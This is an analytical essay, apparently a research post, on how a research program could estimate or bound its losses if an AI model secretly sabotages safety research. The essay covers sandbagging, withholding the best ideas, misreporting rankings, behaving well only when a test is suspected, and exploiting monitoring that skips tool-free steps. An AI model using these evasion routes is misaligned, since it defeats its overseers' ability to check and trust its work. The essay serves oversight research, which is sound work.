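Internal documents were the strongest evidence of intent. They exist because the people in a company have to persuade and instruct one another, but whistleblowers and lawsuits took a long time to make them public. The tobacco industry founded its research committee in 1954, and the settlement that dissolved its successor came in 1998.

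An AI company could read what its agent had written without a lawsuit, and its records could be much more complete than a tobacco company's files. But a model doesn't have to persuade colleagues, so it may never write down its aim. Copies of the same model could act on a shared aim without exchanging messages.

Comparing research by funder would be easier to adapt to AI models. If teams using one model studied hard-to-measure safety questions much less often than teams using another model or none, the difference would need explaining. But teams choose their own tools, so it might reflect which teams prefer which model. Assigning models at random would remove that problem. Even then, the comparison could show that the model had changed the agenda, but not that it had done so deliberately. No comparison would be possible if every team used the same model.

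People who studied the tobacco and sugar industries knew what the companies wanted, so they could look directly for neglected research on smoking or on eating less sugar. With an AI system, researchers may not know what aim to suspect, so they would have to compare many topics and would find some differences by chance.

Researchers would probably learn least from interviews. People who followed advice that looked good may not remember being influenced by it, and an agent that misreported its ranking could also misreport its reasons.

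## Estimating the loss from evidence

Estimating the loss from sabotage of research direction requires comparing what a research program achieved with what it would have achieved under another agenda. Nobody can observe the second quantity, so an estimate needs a proxy for it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report provides a framework for estimating this loss but does not give a number. As thezvi describes it, the report splits each risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi accepts the split as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the parts. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, the report expresses its ratings in words, such as "low" and "somewhat low". Anthropic grants that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect,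 but argues that it is unlikely to be catastrophic and that people could catch it.

Five methods could in principle supply a number for the harm from a worse agenda.

### Comparing safety research with other research

A model that sandbags only on safety should do worse on safety projects than we would expect from its other work. A company could compare how often the model succeeds on safety projects and on other projects, such as making models cheaper to run, and treat the shortfall as the loss. This uses the model's success rate on the other projects as an estimate of what it can do when it tries.

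But a shortfall can have several causes:

shortfall = extra difficulty of safety work + weaker skill at safety work + sandbagging

Anthropic cautioned in its February report that research areas differ too much for it to be confident that the comparison would reveal sandbagging.

Suppose a model finds a useful improvement in 30% of efficiency projects and 18% of lie-detection projects. The efficiency team can measure success in minutes and has years of well-tested code to build on, while the lie-detection team may have to build its own test and then argue about what the test shows. For these reasons alone, an honest model might do 5, 12 or 20 points worse on lie detection than on efficiency. To know how much of the gap comes from sandbagging, the company would need an honest model's score on the same lie-detection projects, which it doesn't have.

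Tracking changes between models removes some of the problem, because a constant difference in difficulty cancels out. Anthropic reports that its models have improved in similar patterns on safety-relevant and capability-focused evaluation tasks, which is mildly reassuring. However, the expected improvement depends on how one measures it. Suppose an older model that the company trusts succeeds on 40% of other tasks and 20% of safety tasks, and a newer one succeeds on 70% and 40%. The newer model's expected safety score could be:

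- 50%, if honest models gain the same number of percentage points in both areas
- 47%, if their odds of success grow by the same factor
- 35%, if their success rates grow by the same factor

The newer model is therefore 10 points short, 7 points short or 5 points ahead, depending on the assumption, and the data don't show which one is right. The comparison also misses any sandbagging that the older model did to the same degree. Most evaluation tasks have checkable answers, so steady improvement on them is weak evidence of the quality of a model's proposals in a planning meeting.

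The passage on diffuse sandbagging in Anthropic's April update doesn't repeat the caveat about research areas. It relies more on researchers noticing the sandbagging, since they "pay close attention to the quality of Claude's research output". Anthropic argues that the chance of detection rises with the size of the risk, so rare, mild sandbagging might escape notice but would do little damage, while frequent, severe sandbagging would be obvious during early internal use.

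That argument seems right for buggy code, because researchers know what working code looks like. It is weaker for ideas, because researchers can't compare the model's proposals with the ones it left out. And if a few ideas hold much of the value, a model could do severe damage by withholding ideas very rarely.

### Comparing the model's ideas with those of people and other models

A research program could instead put the same question to the model, a group of people and models from other companies. The others' ideas stand in for those an honest model would have proposed. If the others repeatedly propose a good idea that the model never mentions, the program has found a gap in the model's answers.

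The overlap between lists can even suggest how many ideas are missing from all of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it and counting the tags in a second catch. For ideas, the equivalent calculation is:

total ideas ≈ (ideas on list 1 × ideas on list 2) / ideas on both lists

Suppose two models each produce a list of 200 good ideas, and 40 ideas appear on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 200 / 40 = 1,000 good ideas. The lists contain 360 different ideas, so about 640 are on neither list.

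This works only if the lists are independent, and lists from models trained on much the same text are not. If shared training data raised the overlap from 40 to 120, the estimated total would fall to 333. The lists would then contain 280 different ideas, so the estimate of missing ideas would be only about 53 when the real number was 720. Shared training data therefore makes the loss look smaller than it is. A list from people should help because their blind spots differ from the models', though it would help less if they had been reading summaries that the same models wrote.

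A gap between two models may also come from a difference in skill. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked 13 language models to rank proposed changes to the training of a small model by how much each would help. They scored the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the truth. Without access to past experiments, the models scored between −0.36 and 0.62. When all were given the same records of past experiments, they scored between 0.64 and 0.90. Anyone comparing models should therefore give them the same background material first, or they may mistake a model's lack of knowledge for deliberate withholding.

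Even when a gap is real, the resulting loss is hard to estimate. Honest models probably leave many gaps too, as the low coverage that Zhong and colleagues found suggests, and some gaps may do no harm. Chen and colleagues sorted their agents' methods for fixing alignment failures into families and measured how widely the agents spread their attempts. This breadth did not correlate with how much the agents improved the scores. Counting missing families would therefore have suggested a loss where, at least on those benchmarks, there was no sign of one.

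The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. Chen and colleagues' agents beat the best human idea on every problem where a comparison was possible, so comparing them with people showed no shortfall. A model that held back its best ideas could still pass that test if its second-best ideas were better than the best human ones. Only the comparison with other models gives any evidence of what an honest model would have done, and only if those models are honest and about as capable.

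### Assigning projects at random

A research program could also toss a coin to decide whether people choose each upcoming project with the model's advice, as usual, or without it. The same staff then carry out both kinds of project with the same tools, and the program compares the success rates. The projects chosen without the model stand in for the agenda the program would have followed on its own. The coin toss keeps the comparison from being skewed by cautious teams avoiding the model or by the model getting the hard questions.

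Suppose 20% of projects succeed when people choose them alone and 14% when the model advises. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of projects needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86) / (0.20 − 0.14)² ≈ 610

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by luck. Because n depends on the square of the difference, small losses need enormous trials:

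| Success rate without the model's advice | Success rate with it | Projects needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 20% | 14% | about 610 |
| 20% | 18% | about 6,000 |
| 20% | 19% | about 25,000 |

The bottom row may be the most relevant. If a model withholds only the best 1% of ideas, and all of them would have succeeded, the success rate falls by at most about one percentage point. Under the heavier-tailed distributions discussed earlier, the same omission could remove more than a fifth of the program's value. Comparing average values instead of success rates may not help. A Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 has infinite variance, so the usual sample-size formula does not apply and one lucky project can determine the result.

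Trials of this size are not feasible for most human research. Si and colleagues' follow-up study averaged 103 hours per idea, and at that rate 1,220 projects would take one person more than 60 years of full-time work.

Automated projects are far cheaper. Chen and colleagues had five agents work on a problem for at most 48 hours, and they produced roughly 150 scored methods, or one for no more than about every 1.6 agent-hours. At $4 per agent-hour, 1,220 methods would cost under $8,000 in model use, plus computing power. But projects are this cheap only if their results can be scored automatically, and if the agents are copies of the suspect model, they could sabotage the projects that people chose.

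Chen and colleagues ran something close to a small version of this trial, comparing 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that started from the agents' choice. A trial with 30 runs in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, ignoring any extra precision from matching the runs by problem. It would probably miss a smaller loss.

The trial also measures the loss only against the no-model baseline. To measure how much more it would have gained with an honest model, the program would need a third group of projects, chosen with a model it already trusts.

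Ideas will also spread between the groups, which shrinks the measured difference. People choosing projects on their own will remember what the model suggested last month, and a success in one group will inspire work in the other. The program could limit this by randomising whole teams, but few programs have more than a handful of teams, let alone 610. A project can also be valuable mainly for the work it makes possible later, and randomising teams would capture that value where randomising projects misses it.

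Some research funders already allocate grants partly by chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for one type of exploratory grant since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its reviewers can't choose between applications. Funders have mainly learned from these schemes that a lottery is practical and that researchers will apply to one. There is much less evidence on whether a lottery selects better or worse projects than reviewers do, since the draws cover few grants and research takes years to produce results. Reviewers also screen the applications first, so the lotteries provide little evidence about the rejected ones.

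A research program could estimate how much good work it turned down by running a random sample of the proposals it rejected. Suppose it rejects 400 proposals on the model's advice, runs 20 of them chosen at random, and three succeed. Each of the 20 represents 20 proposals, so the program would estimate that about 60 of the 400 would have succeeded. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 13 to 152. This is still better than the evidence from the National Institutes of Health, which covers only funded grants, but it leaves out research that nobody proposed.

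### Testing the model on later discoveries

Researchers continue to make discoveries after the date when a language model's training data end. A program could give the model the literature up to that date, ask for promising ideas, and count how many of the later discoveries it proposes. Zhong and colleagues did something similar with papers from 2026 in the comparison of whole research fields described earlier. The later discoveries stand in for the ideas an honest model could have had, so the test would reveal some ideas that the model withheld but someone else found.

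To turn the count into a loss, the program has to know how many discoveries an honest model would have proposed. If it knew the honest rate was exactly 10%, it would need about 240 discoveries for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 5%. If it had to estimate the honest rate from another model, it would need about 430 discoveries from each model. But nobody knows the honest rate for a new model that is more capable than any before it.

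Another difficulty is leakage, since the model may already have seen the answers. Wen and colleagues guarded against this when they tested whether a model could predict research outcomes. They required at least one of the two methods in each test pair to have appeared after June 1, 2024, when the base model's training data ended. Their search tool could retrieve only papers from before that date, and they told the language models that summarised the methods to leave out any results.

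These precautions are sensible but leave gaps. Researchers often discuss an idea in talks, workshop papers and online posts for months before they publish it, so the model may have read about a discovery before its official date. An evaluator may also fail to keep the model off the internet. thezvi points to an Anthropic evaluation with 141,006 instances of unintended open internet access, which the company noticed only in a large retrospective review. Leakage can hide a loss because it raises the model's score, so a model that withholds half its ideas but has seen some of the answers might score as well as an honest one.

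A model that recognises the test can also hide a loss by doing its best whenever it thinks someone is checking. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic looked for signs that the model suspected a test, using tools that interpret its internal activity. During behavioural testing, Claude Mythos Preview had this suspicion in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it in its reasoning.

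Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and never has this suspicion in ordinary work. If it recognises a share q of the tests:

measured loss = (1 − q) × actual loss

At q = 0.29, the test would show 71% of the actual loss, and an evaluator who knew q could correct for it. But the 29% comes from a different kind of test, and a model that suspects a test may not act on the suspicion. A request for new ideas based only on literature from two years ago is also unusually easy to recognise as a test. If q were 0.95, the test would show 5% of the loss, and a small error in q would make the correction useless. thezvi argues that test recognition could undermine alignment assessments quite a bit in general, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. That seems right, because such a model has the most reason to look for tests.

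A slower version of the method avoids both problems. The program saves what the model recommends in its ordinary planning work, then waits a few years to see what the field discovers. The model can't have read about a discovery that nobody has made, and it has no special test to recognise. But by then the program will have replaced the model many times. The discoveries will also depend partly on the model, since people may have followed its advice. And if other laboratories use the same model, the field is less likely to discover an idea that it withholds, so the comparison is more likely to miss the omission.

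### Forecasting the projects not chosen

If a forecaster could predict how rejected projects would have turned out, a program could price its agenda without running them:

estimated loss = forecast value of the best available projects − forecast value of the chosen projects

The forecast stands in for the missing result, so the estimate is only as good as the forecaster.

Wen and colleagues' trained version of GPT-4.1, described earlier, is less useful for estimating the loss than its 77% accuracy suggests. It predicts which of two methods is better but not by how much, so it can't distinguish a trivial mistake from a disastrous one. Its 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas comes from only 33 pairs, each comparing a new idea with an existing baseline. The margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing.

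The forecaster also had mild biases that could distort an estimate of the loss. Wen and colleagues used a language model to propose features that the forecaster might be relying on, such as an idea's mathematical complexity, and tested 289 of them. The forecaster's accuracy averaged 81.3% when a feature pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it did not. Complexity and specialisation were among the features that reduced accuracy most, so the forecaster would tend to overestimate the value of rejected projects that were complicated or narrow.

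*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports that its small trained models matched or beat leading models at comparing research ideas, so a research program could train its own forecaster instead of asking a model it suspects of sabotage. But the paper covers only natural language processing, and it doesn't establish how much such a forecaster would help people choosing among ideas.

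Wang and colleagues, in work published in October 2026, come closer to estimating the size of the loss. They used Claude Opus 5 to predict how large an improvement a proposed change would bring, and tested its predictions against 2,653 records of real experiments in nine settings. The experiments had taken 171,862 hours on high-end chips. Some trained small language models from scratch, others improved existing models at mathematics or coding, and others made a model run faster.

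When the forecaster could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting, its average rank correlation with the true results rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other settings also helped, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 across five settings in which small language models were trained from scratch. More reasoning helped much less. In one setting, raising the forecaster's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records and keeping the effort at its lowest raised it to 0.89.

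Wang and colleagues then had each method choose three of 16 candidate changes, and measured the improvement lost by missing the best one. All 16 had already been run, so they could measure this loss exactly.

| Average improvement lost | Random choice | Claude Opus 5, no records | Nearest neighbours | Claude Opus 5, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
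| Coding (percentage points) | 4.16 | 2.20 | 2.12 | 0.83 |
| Running speed (tokens per second) | 4.31 | 3.60 | 1.62 | 2.53 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the loss from sandbagging on selection. If a model could choose coding experiments as well as Claude Opus 5 with records but secretly chose them at random, the program would lose about 3.3 percentage points of improvement in each set of 16 compared with an honest model. A model that deliberately avoided the best candidates would cause a larger loss.

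The loss may be smaller over a whole project, because a good candidate rejected in one round can be chosen in the next. When Wang and colleagues ran eight rounds of selection in one setting, the forecaster without records ended with a best improvement about 14% smaller than the one with records from that setting. Repeated rounds help an honest but poorly informed forecaster, but a saboteur could keep rejecting the same candidate.

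The nearest-neighbour column may interest a program that distrusts its models. This simple statistical method predicts a result from the results of similar past experiments, and it has no aims that could lead it to misreport results. It lost less than Claude Opus 5 without records in all five settings for which Wang and colleagues had earlier experiments. In the running-speed setting, it also lost less than Claude Opus 5 with records.

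The simple method did badly when the only records came from other settings. In one case it predicted that a change would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the system already used a version of that improvement, and the change made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the damage almost exactly, even without records. So the simple method can be used to check a model's advice on familiar kinds of experiment, but it is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones, where a research program needs the most help.

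Noise in the forecasts can create an apparent loss where none exists. Suppose 20 projects are equally good, the program chooses one, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest forecast among the other 19 will exceed the chosen project's by about 18 on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error. To avoid this, one forecaster can pick the best rejected project and another, with independent errors, can estimate its value. Two copies of the same model would share too many errors for this to work well.

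Forecasting a safety agenda is harder still. Wang and colleagues note in their ethics statement that better prediction could speed up safety or capabilities research. But the experiments in their records all have a numerical result, so a forecaster trained on such records would probably estimate the value of measurable projects well and vague ones badly. A program that relied on it could underestimate the loss from neglecting safety questions that are hard to measure.

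None of the studies and company reports described here estimates what a program has lost to sabotage of its research direction. Anthropic's reports estimate how much sandbagging could slow a specific experiment or safeguard, and Wang and colleagues price poor choices among known candidates, whatever the reason for them. The methods also differ in which baseline they address, and none can identify an idea that nobody ever states:

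| What the program compares | Baseline it addresses | Can it account for an idea nobody stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research with other research | Honest model | Only as part of an unexplained shortfall |
| The model's ideas with people's ideas | No model | Overlap may suggest how many are missing, but not what they are |
| The model's ideas with other models' ideas | Honest model, if the others are honest and equally able | As above, with a greater risk of shared gaps |
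| Randomly assigned projects chosen with and without the model | No model | No |
| The model's ideas with later discoveries | Honest model, if its success rate is known | Only if someone states it later |
| Forecasts for chosen and rejected projects | Honest model, for choices among known options | No |

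## Bounding the loss without detecting it

An upper bound on a loss is a limit that the true figure can't exceed as long as certain conditions hold, whereas an estimate should be close to the true figure. If a shop never keeps more than $200 in its till, a dishonest cashier who empties it can't take more than $200. The owner has to make sure the till never holds more than that, but doesn't have to catch the cashier or even suspect anyone. The limit doesn't cover sales lost when the cashier turns customers away.

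A bound on the loss from sabotage would suit research programs because they can't observe the work that sabotage prevented. A program can't lose more than everything it would have achieved with an honest model, but a useful bound has to be much lower than that. It also has to hold whatever the agent does, and depend only on conditions that the program can check without trusting the agent.

### Limits on how far an agent can slow a project

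Anthropic has published something close to a bound on one kind of damage, the extra time that selective sandbagging could add to a specific experiment or safeguard. It gave a limit in its pilot risk report, finalised in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), in its February 2026 risk report, and in its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Model | Longest likely time to implement | Premise |
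|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 3 times as long | Claude doesn't commonly do any critical part of the work alone, without frequent human participation and review |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 times as long | The same |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times as long, if the project is the main priority of at least one staff member | Anthropic doesn't trust Claude with any critical part of the work without human review, validation of important results, code review and automated bug detection |

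Anthropic doesn't derive these numbers from the premises. The reasoning is presumably that someone who works on a project every day knows roughly how long each step should take, and would intervene if the model took far longer.

Even at face value, a factor of four allows a large loss. If implementation normally takes a share h of a project's time and sandbagging makes it take four times as long, the whole project takes this many times as long:

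(1 − h) + 4h = 1 + 3h

When implementation is half the work, projects take 2.5 times as long, and the program completes 40% as many in a year. When implementation is nearly all the work, it completes about a quarter as many. A deadline can make the loss in value greater. Suppose a safeguard would take three months to build and the company will deploy a new system in six. If sandbagging stretches the work to twelve months, the safeguard contributes nothing to that deployment.

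The figure is also weaker than a true bound because it is a judgement about what is likely. Anthropic wrote that a larger slowdown would be "unlikely", without giving a probability. If the chance of a larger slowdown were one in ten, the figure would give no upper limit on the damage in those cases.

The premises have become harder to satisfy as the models have improved. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous action, so people had to stay closely involved. In April 2026, it described Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. It also found Mythos Preview better than earlier models at keeping its plans out of its written reasoning. Anthropic said in all three reports that it expects this part of its argument to weaken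 over time.

The limit rose from three to four between October and February, while the stated premise stayed the same. In April the number didn't change, but Anthropic applied it only to projects that are someone's main priority. That leaves out side projects and exploratory work that agents run with occasional supervision. Alongside this narrower limit, Anthropic added a claim about sabotage of results, that sandbagging on the covered projects would be unlikely to lead to fundamentally incorrect conclusions about a whole project.

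Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers newer models, including an internal one, Model 2, that the company considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, so the higher rating is not evidence that sandbagging has become more damaging. But the limit that Anthropic set for Mythos Preview should be applied to newer models only if its premises still hold, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. thezvi reads the August report as implying that Claude Opus 4.8, rather than people, now does most of the company's internal code review. A Claude model reviewing another Claude model's work may catch honest mistakes, but it is a poor safeguard against an aim that both models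 share.

The more basic limitation is that the figure covers only how a project is carried out, not how it is chosen. In the earlier example of four projects, misreported estimates cut the expected value from 60 to 25.5. An agent could do that and then help the team carry out the worse projects as fast as possible, adding no time to their implementation. The limit applies even less to an idea that the agent withholds, because that idea can't be any staff member's main priority.

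Anthropic also checks advice less closely than code. thezvi reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring skips steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that such steps can't be dangerous. But an agent can recommend the worse of two projects without using a tool, and the monitoring would skip that step.

### Reserving part of the budget for an independent agenda

A research program can protect some of its work from a sabotaging model by reserving part of its budget for people who set their own agenda. These people would have to do without the model's ideas, rankings, forecasts and literature summaries. This protection would work even if nobody knew whether the model was sabotaging anything.

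How much this protects depends on how value grows with budget. If value is proportional to the budget raised to a power b, a reserved share s secures this fraction of what the whole budget would have achieved under the same people:

s^b

| Share reserved | Square root (b = 0.5) | Linear (b = 1) | Increasing returns (b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
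| 50% | 71% | 50% | 35% |

The square root applies to a program that can tell which ideas are best and funds those first. If idea values follow a Pareto distribution with a = 2 and every idea costs the same, the best quarter of ideas hold half the value. The linear case applies to a program that can't rank its ideas at all, so a quarter of the money buys an average quarter of the ideas. In some studies, experts rank research proposals only slightly better than chance, so a cautious program should probably plan for something close to the linear case.

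Increasing returns arise when work needs a minimum scale. If the only project worth doing costs half the budget, reserving a quarter secures nothing.

The percentages above are shares of the no-model baseline, which was 50 units of value a year in the earlier illustration, compared with 180 for an honest model and 84 for a sabotaging one. Reserving a quarter of the budget would secure between 12.5 and 25 units, or 7% to 14% of the value with an honest model. Reserving the whole budget would secure only 50 units, or 28%.

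The table below shows the program's total value with and without the reserve. The last column assumes that the people and the model never fund the same idea, so the values of their work can be added.

| What the model does | No reserve | 25% reserve, linear | 25% reserve, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its honest best | 180 | 147.5 | 181 |
| Sabotages as in the illustration | 84 | 75.5 | 98 |
| Makes its part of the agenda worthless | 0 | 12.5 | 25 |

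In the linear case, the reserve makes the program worse off even with the sabotaging model, because the model still produces more value than people would alone. The reserve helps in this case only if sabotage lowers the value of the rest of the program below 50, the no-model baseline. With strongly diminishing returns, the reserve sacrifices almost no value when the model is honest, since the last quarter of the model's budget would have gone to its weakest ideas. A program could therefore justify a reserve as ordinary diversification, without any suspicion of its model.

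The reserved team could achieve more if it chose its own questions but let the model do the coding and run the experiments. In the illustration, the model's help makes 12 projects possible. If people chose all 12 and each was worth their usual 10 units, the whole budget would produce 120 units, and a quarter of it would secure between 30 and 60. But the model could then slow the reserved projects, so this larger guarantee depends on a separate limit like Anthropic's.

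Reserved staff may also rediscover a withheld idea. Suppose that researchers would find it at a rate of 0.5 a year if all of them searched independently. If only a quarter of them do, the rate falls to 0.125 a year, and the chance that the idea is still missing after two years is 78%. If everyone relied on the model, it would almost certainly still be missing. However, the reserve can't recover ideas that people are unable to find, and those ideas are much of the reason to use a highly capable model.

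Keeping reserved staff independent of the model is harder than setting aside a budget for them. They talk to colleagues who use the model and read papers it helped write. If they pick up the model's view of which approaches are promising, they may pursue the same dead ends.

### Accepting only proposals above a threshold

Economists and computer scientists have studied how to get good proposals from an agent with its own preferences. In the basic problem, the agent finds several options and proposes one. The principal, who hired the agent, can judge the proposal but can't see the other options. The principal can't pay the agent for a better proposal, and can only decide in advance which proposals to accept.

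Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg (2018) studied a rule in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* under which the principal announces a threshold and accepts any proposal whose value reaches it. They showed that, with a suitable threshold, the principal's expected value is at least half the expected value of the best option the agent found. This is true however the agent chooses among the acceptable options, as long as it would rather have one of them accepted than none.

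For the proof, let the value of each option to the principal be an independent random draw, and set the threshold t so that there is a 50% chance that at least one option reaches it.

1. Half the time, at least one option is acceptable, and the agent proposes one worth at least t. This contributes at least t/2 to the principal's expected value.
2. For any particular option, there is at least a 50% chance that all the others fall short. If this option is acceptable, the agent then has no alternative to proposing it, so the principal gets its full value. On average, the principal therefore gets at least half of the amount by which each option exceeds t.
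3. The best option can't be worth more than t plus the total of all these excesses.

Writing xᵢ for the value of option i, and counting the excess as zero when an option falls short:

expected value ≥ ½ × (t + sum of expected excesses over t) ≥ ½ × E[best xᵢ]

The principal can often do much better than half. Suppose an agent finds ten research methods whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of the ten is worth 0.91 on average. If the principal accepts any method worth at least 0.75, there is a 94% chance that the agent has an acceptable one. Even if the agent always proposes the worst acceptable method, the principal gets at least 0.71 on average, or 78% of the best method's average value.

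The theorem behind this guarantee compares the result with the best option the agent found, including options it never mentioned, which is a more demanding comparison than the reserved budget uses. If the agent searched as well as an honest model would, that option is the honest-model baseline. The rule would therefore limit the loss from withheld ideas, even though the team never learns what they were.

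The guarantee disappears if the agent prefers that nothing succeeds. An agent trying to slow safety research gains nothing from having a good proposal accepted. It can search, find an excellent method, and report that it found nothing above the threshold. The team's guaranteed value is then zero, and lowering the threshold doesn't help.

The team could try to change the agent's incentives by replacing any agent that returns without an acceptable proposal. An agent that wanted to stay in use might then offer something that barely passed, and the guarantee would apply again. This works only if the agent cares more about staying in use than about slowing the research. It may not care about being replaced if its successor is likely to share its aim. The policy would also replace some honest agents, since in the example an honest search finds no acceptable proposal about 6% of the time.

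Even for an agent that wants its proposals accepted, the guarantee depends on two more practical conditions. The team has to know roughly how good the agent's options are likely to be, or it can't choose a suitable threshold. It may have little idea if the agent is a new model that is more capable than its predecessors. The team also has to judge the value of a proposal correctly, which it could do in a project like the one by Chen and colleagues, where a separate program scored each finished method on benchmarks. For a plan to study an open-ended safety question, the team would be applying the threshold to people's opinion of the plan, and an agent could pass it with a proposal that only looked good.

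The guarantee also depends on how thoroughly the agent searches. If it considers two methods instead of ten, the chance of finding an acceptable one falls from 94% to 44%, and the guaranteed value falls from 0.71 to 0.33. The basic theorem takes the number of options as given, so it doesn't limit the loss from an agent that sandbags during the search.

Mark Armstrong and John Vickers (2010) had studied a similar problem in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*. They looked for the best rule for a principal who knows the likely mix of projects, whereas Kleinberg and Kleinberg wanted a simple rule with a guaranteed result. Armstrong and Vickers found that the principal should forbid some projects that would be better than nothing, because the agent will then sometimes propose a better one. But when the agent has to work to find projects, a more permissive rule can be worthwhile, because a strict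 one gives the agent less reason to look. A research team would face the same trade-off, because a high threshold that discourages mediocre proposals may also discourage the effort needed to find good ones.

In both models, the agent can always decline to propose anything, so rules of this kind are better suited to an agent with a bias than to one that opposes the research. For example, to get its proposals accepted, an agent that prefers easily measured questions would have to find ones that are also valuable.

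### Learning which advisers to follow

A program that consults several advisers could instead weight each adviser by its record. The advisers might be models from different companies, individual researchers or simple statistical methods. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) introduced an algorithm for this called EXP4. In each round, each adviser recommends one of several options, and the program chooses an option and gets feedback only on how well that option did.

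EXP4 begins by giving every adviser the same weight. Each round then has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks an option at random, with probabilities that match the weighted recommendations. If three of five equally weighted advisers recommend option A, it picks A with a probability of 60%.
2. The program tries that option and gives the result a score from 0 to 1.
3. The algorithm divides the score by the probability of having picked the option. If A scores 0.6, the adjusted score is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. This correction makes up for the fact that the program rarely tries unpopular options, so that their advisers get fair credit on average.
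4. Every adviser who recommended the option gains weight in proportion to an exponential function of the adjusted score.

The shortfall compared with following the best single adviser throughout is called regret. A later analysis shows that, for T rounds, K options and N advisers, the expected regret of a version of EXP4 is at most:

√(2 × T × K × ln N)

This limit is the sum of two losses that depend on the learning rate η. The first, (ln N)/η, comes from taking a long time to find the best adviser when the weights change slowly. The second, ηTK/2, comes from giving too much weight to lucky results when the weights change quickly. Choosing η to minimize the sum gives the formula.

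The guarantee doesn't depend on the advisers' motives. Four of the five could be saboteurs working together, and the program would still do nearly as well as if it had followed the fifth throughout, provided it ran enough rounds. Nobody would need to prove that an adviser had misled the program, which can take thousands of choices when the adviser reverses only some of its advice.

But "enough rounds" can be a great many. For five advisers and ten options:

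| Rounds | Largest expected regret | As a share of the highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 500 | 127 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 401 | 8% |
| 50,000 | 1,269 | 2.5% |

Over 50 rounds, the guarantee is almost useless. If the best adviser would have earned a total of 30, a permitted shortfall of 40 does not rule out any outcome.

A team that runs one three-month project at a time would need 1,250 years to complete 5,000 rounds. Automated research makes that many rounds feasible for some problems. At the cost per method in Chen and colleagues' project, 5,000 methods would require about $32,000 in model use, plus computing power. But each score has to arrive soon enough to influence later choices, and many safety questions have no score.

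The guarantee also works poorly when some research results are worth far more than others. It limits the total shortfall on a scale where 1 is the highest possible score in a single round. Suppose the best possible result is worth 100 times as much as an average one. An average result then scores 0.01, and 5,000 of them total only 50, which is less than the permitted shortfall of 401, so the guarantee again sets no effective limit. The program could avoid this by scoring every project as a success or a failure, but then the 401 permitted failures could include all the projects that mattered most, and a patient saboteur could give good advice on minor choices to gain influence over major ones.

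Regret measures performance only against the advisers the program consulted. Suppose one of the ten options is worth 1 every time, but all five advisers recommend options worth 0.2. EXP4 will match the best adviser and still lose 80% of the available value. If the advisers are copies of the same model, or different models with the same blind spots, consulting more of them does little to prevent this loss.

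The program can improve the comparison by including the team's own ranking as one of the advisers. Given enough rounds, it will then do nearly as well as the team's ranking would have done on those options, which protects the no-model baseline against steering. A trusted model of equal ability would protect the honest-model baseline in the same way, but a program with such a model could use it instead of the suspect one.

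None of this helps with a withheld idea. EXP4 learns which advisers to follow when choosing from a list of options, so it can't try an option that nobody has listed.

### Whether any bound covers withheld ideas

The four methods protect against different kinds of sabotage:

| Method | Slow work on a chosen project | Steering among known options | Withheld ideas | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's factor of four | Yes, for closely supervised projects | No | No | Not stated, but probably the honest model |
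| Reserved budget | Only if the reserved team works without the model | Yes, for the reserved share | Only ideas that the reserved team finds | No model |
| Acceptance threshold | No | Yes, if the agent wants its proposals accepted | Yes, on the same condition | Honest model, if the agent searches properly |
| Learning from advisers | No | Yes, over many rounds with prompt scores | No | Best adviser consulted |

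Only the acceptance threshold limits the loss from withheld ideas against the honest-model baseline, and it fails for an agent that opposes the research.

A better rule probably won't close this gap if it relies only on what the model states. Models A and B in the earlier comparison each stated 100 good ideas in 1,000 questions, but model B withheld another 200. Any bound a team derives from the record must therefore cover both models. It must also cover a model that found a good idea on every question and withheld 900 of them.

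The team could tighten the bound if it knew the highest rate at which the model could find good ideas. If that rate is m, a model that states good ideas on 10% of questions withholds them on at most this share:

m − 0.10

With m at 30%, that would be 200 ideas in 1,000 questions. But tests of ability establish only a minimum for m, because a model that does badly may not have tried. Results from people or other models don't set a maximum either, since the new model may be better than all of them. Failed attempts to train the model to do better would suggest a low m, but only if the model didn't resist the training.

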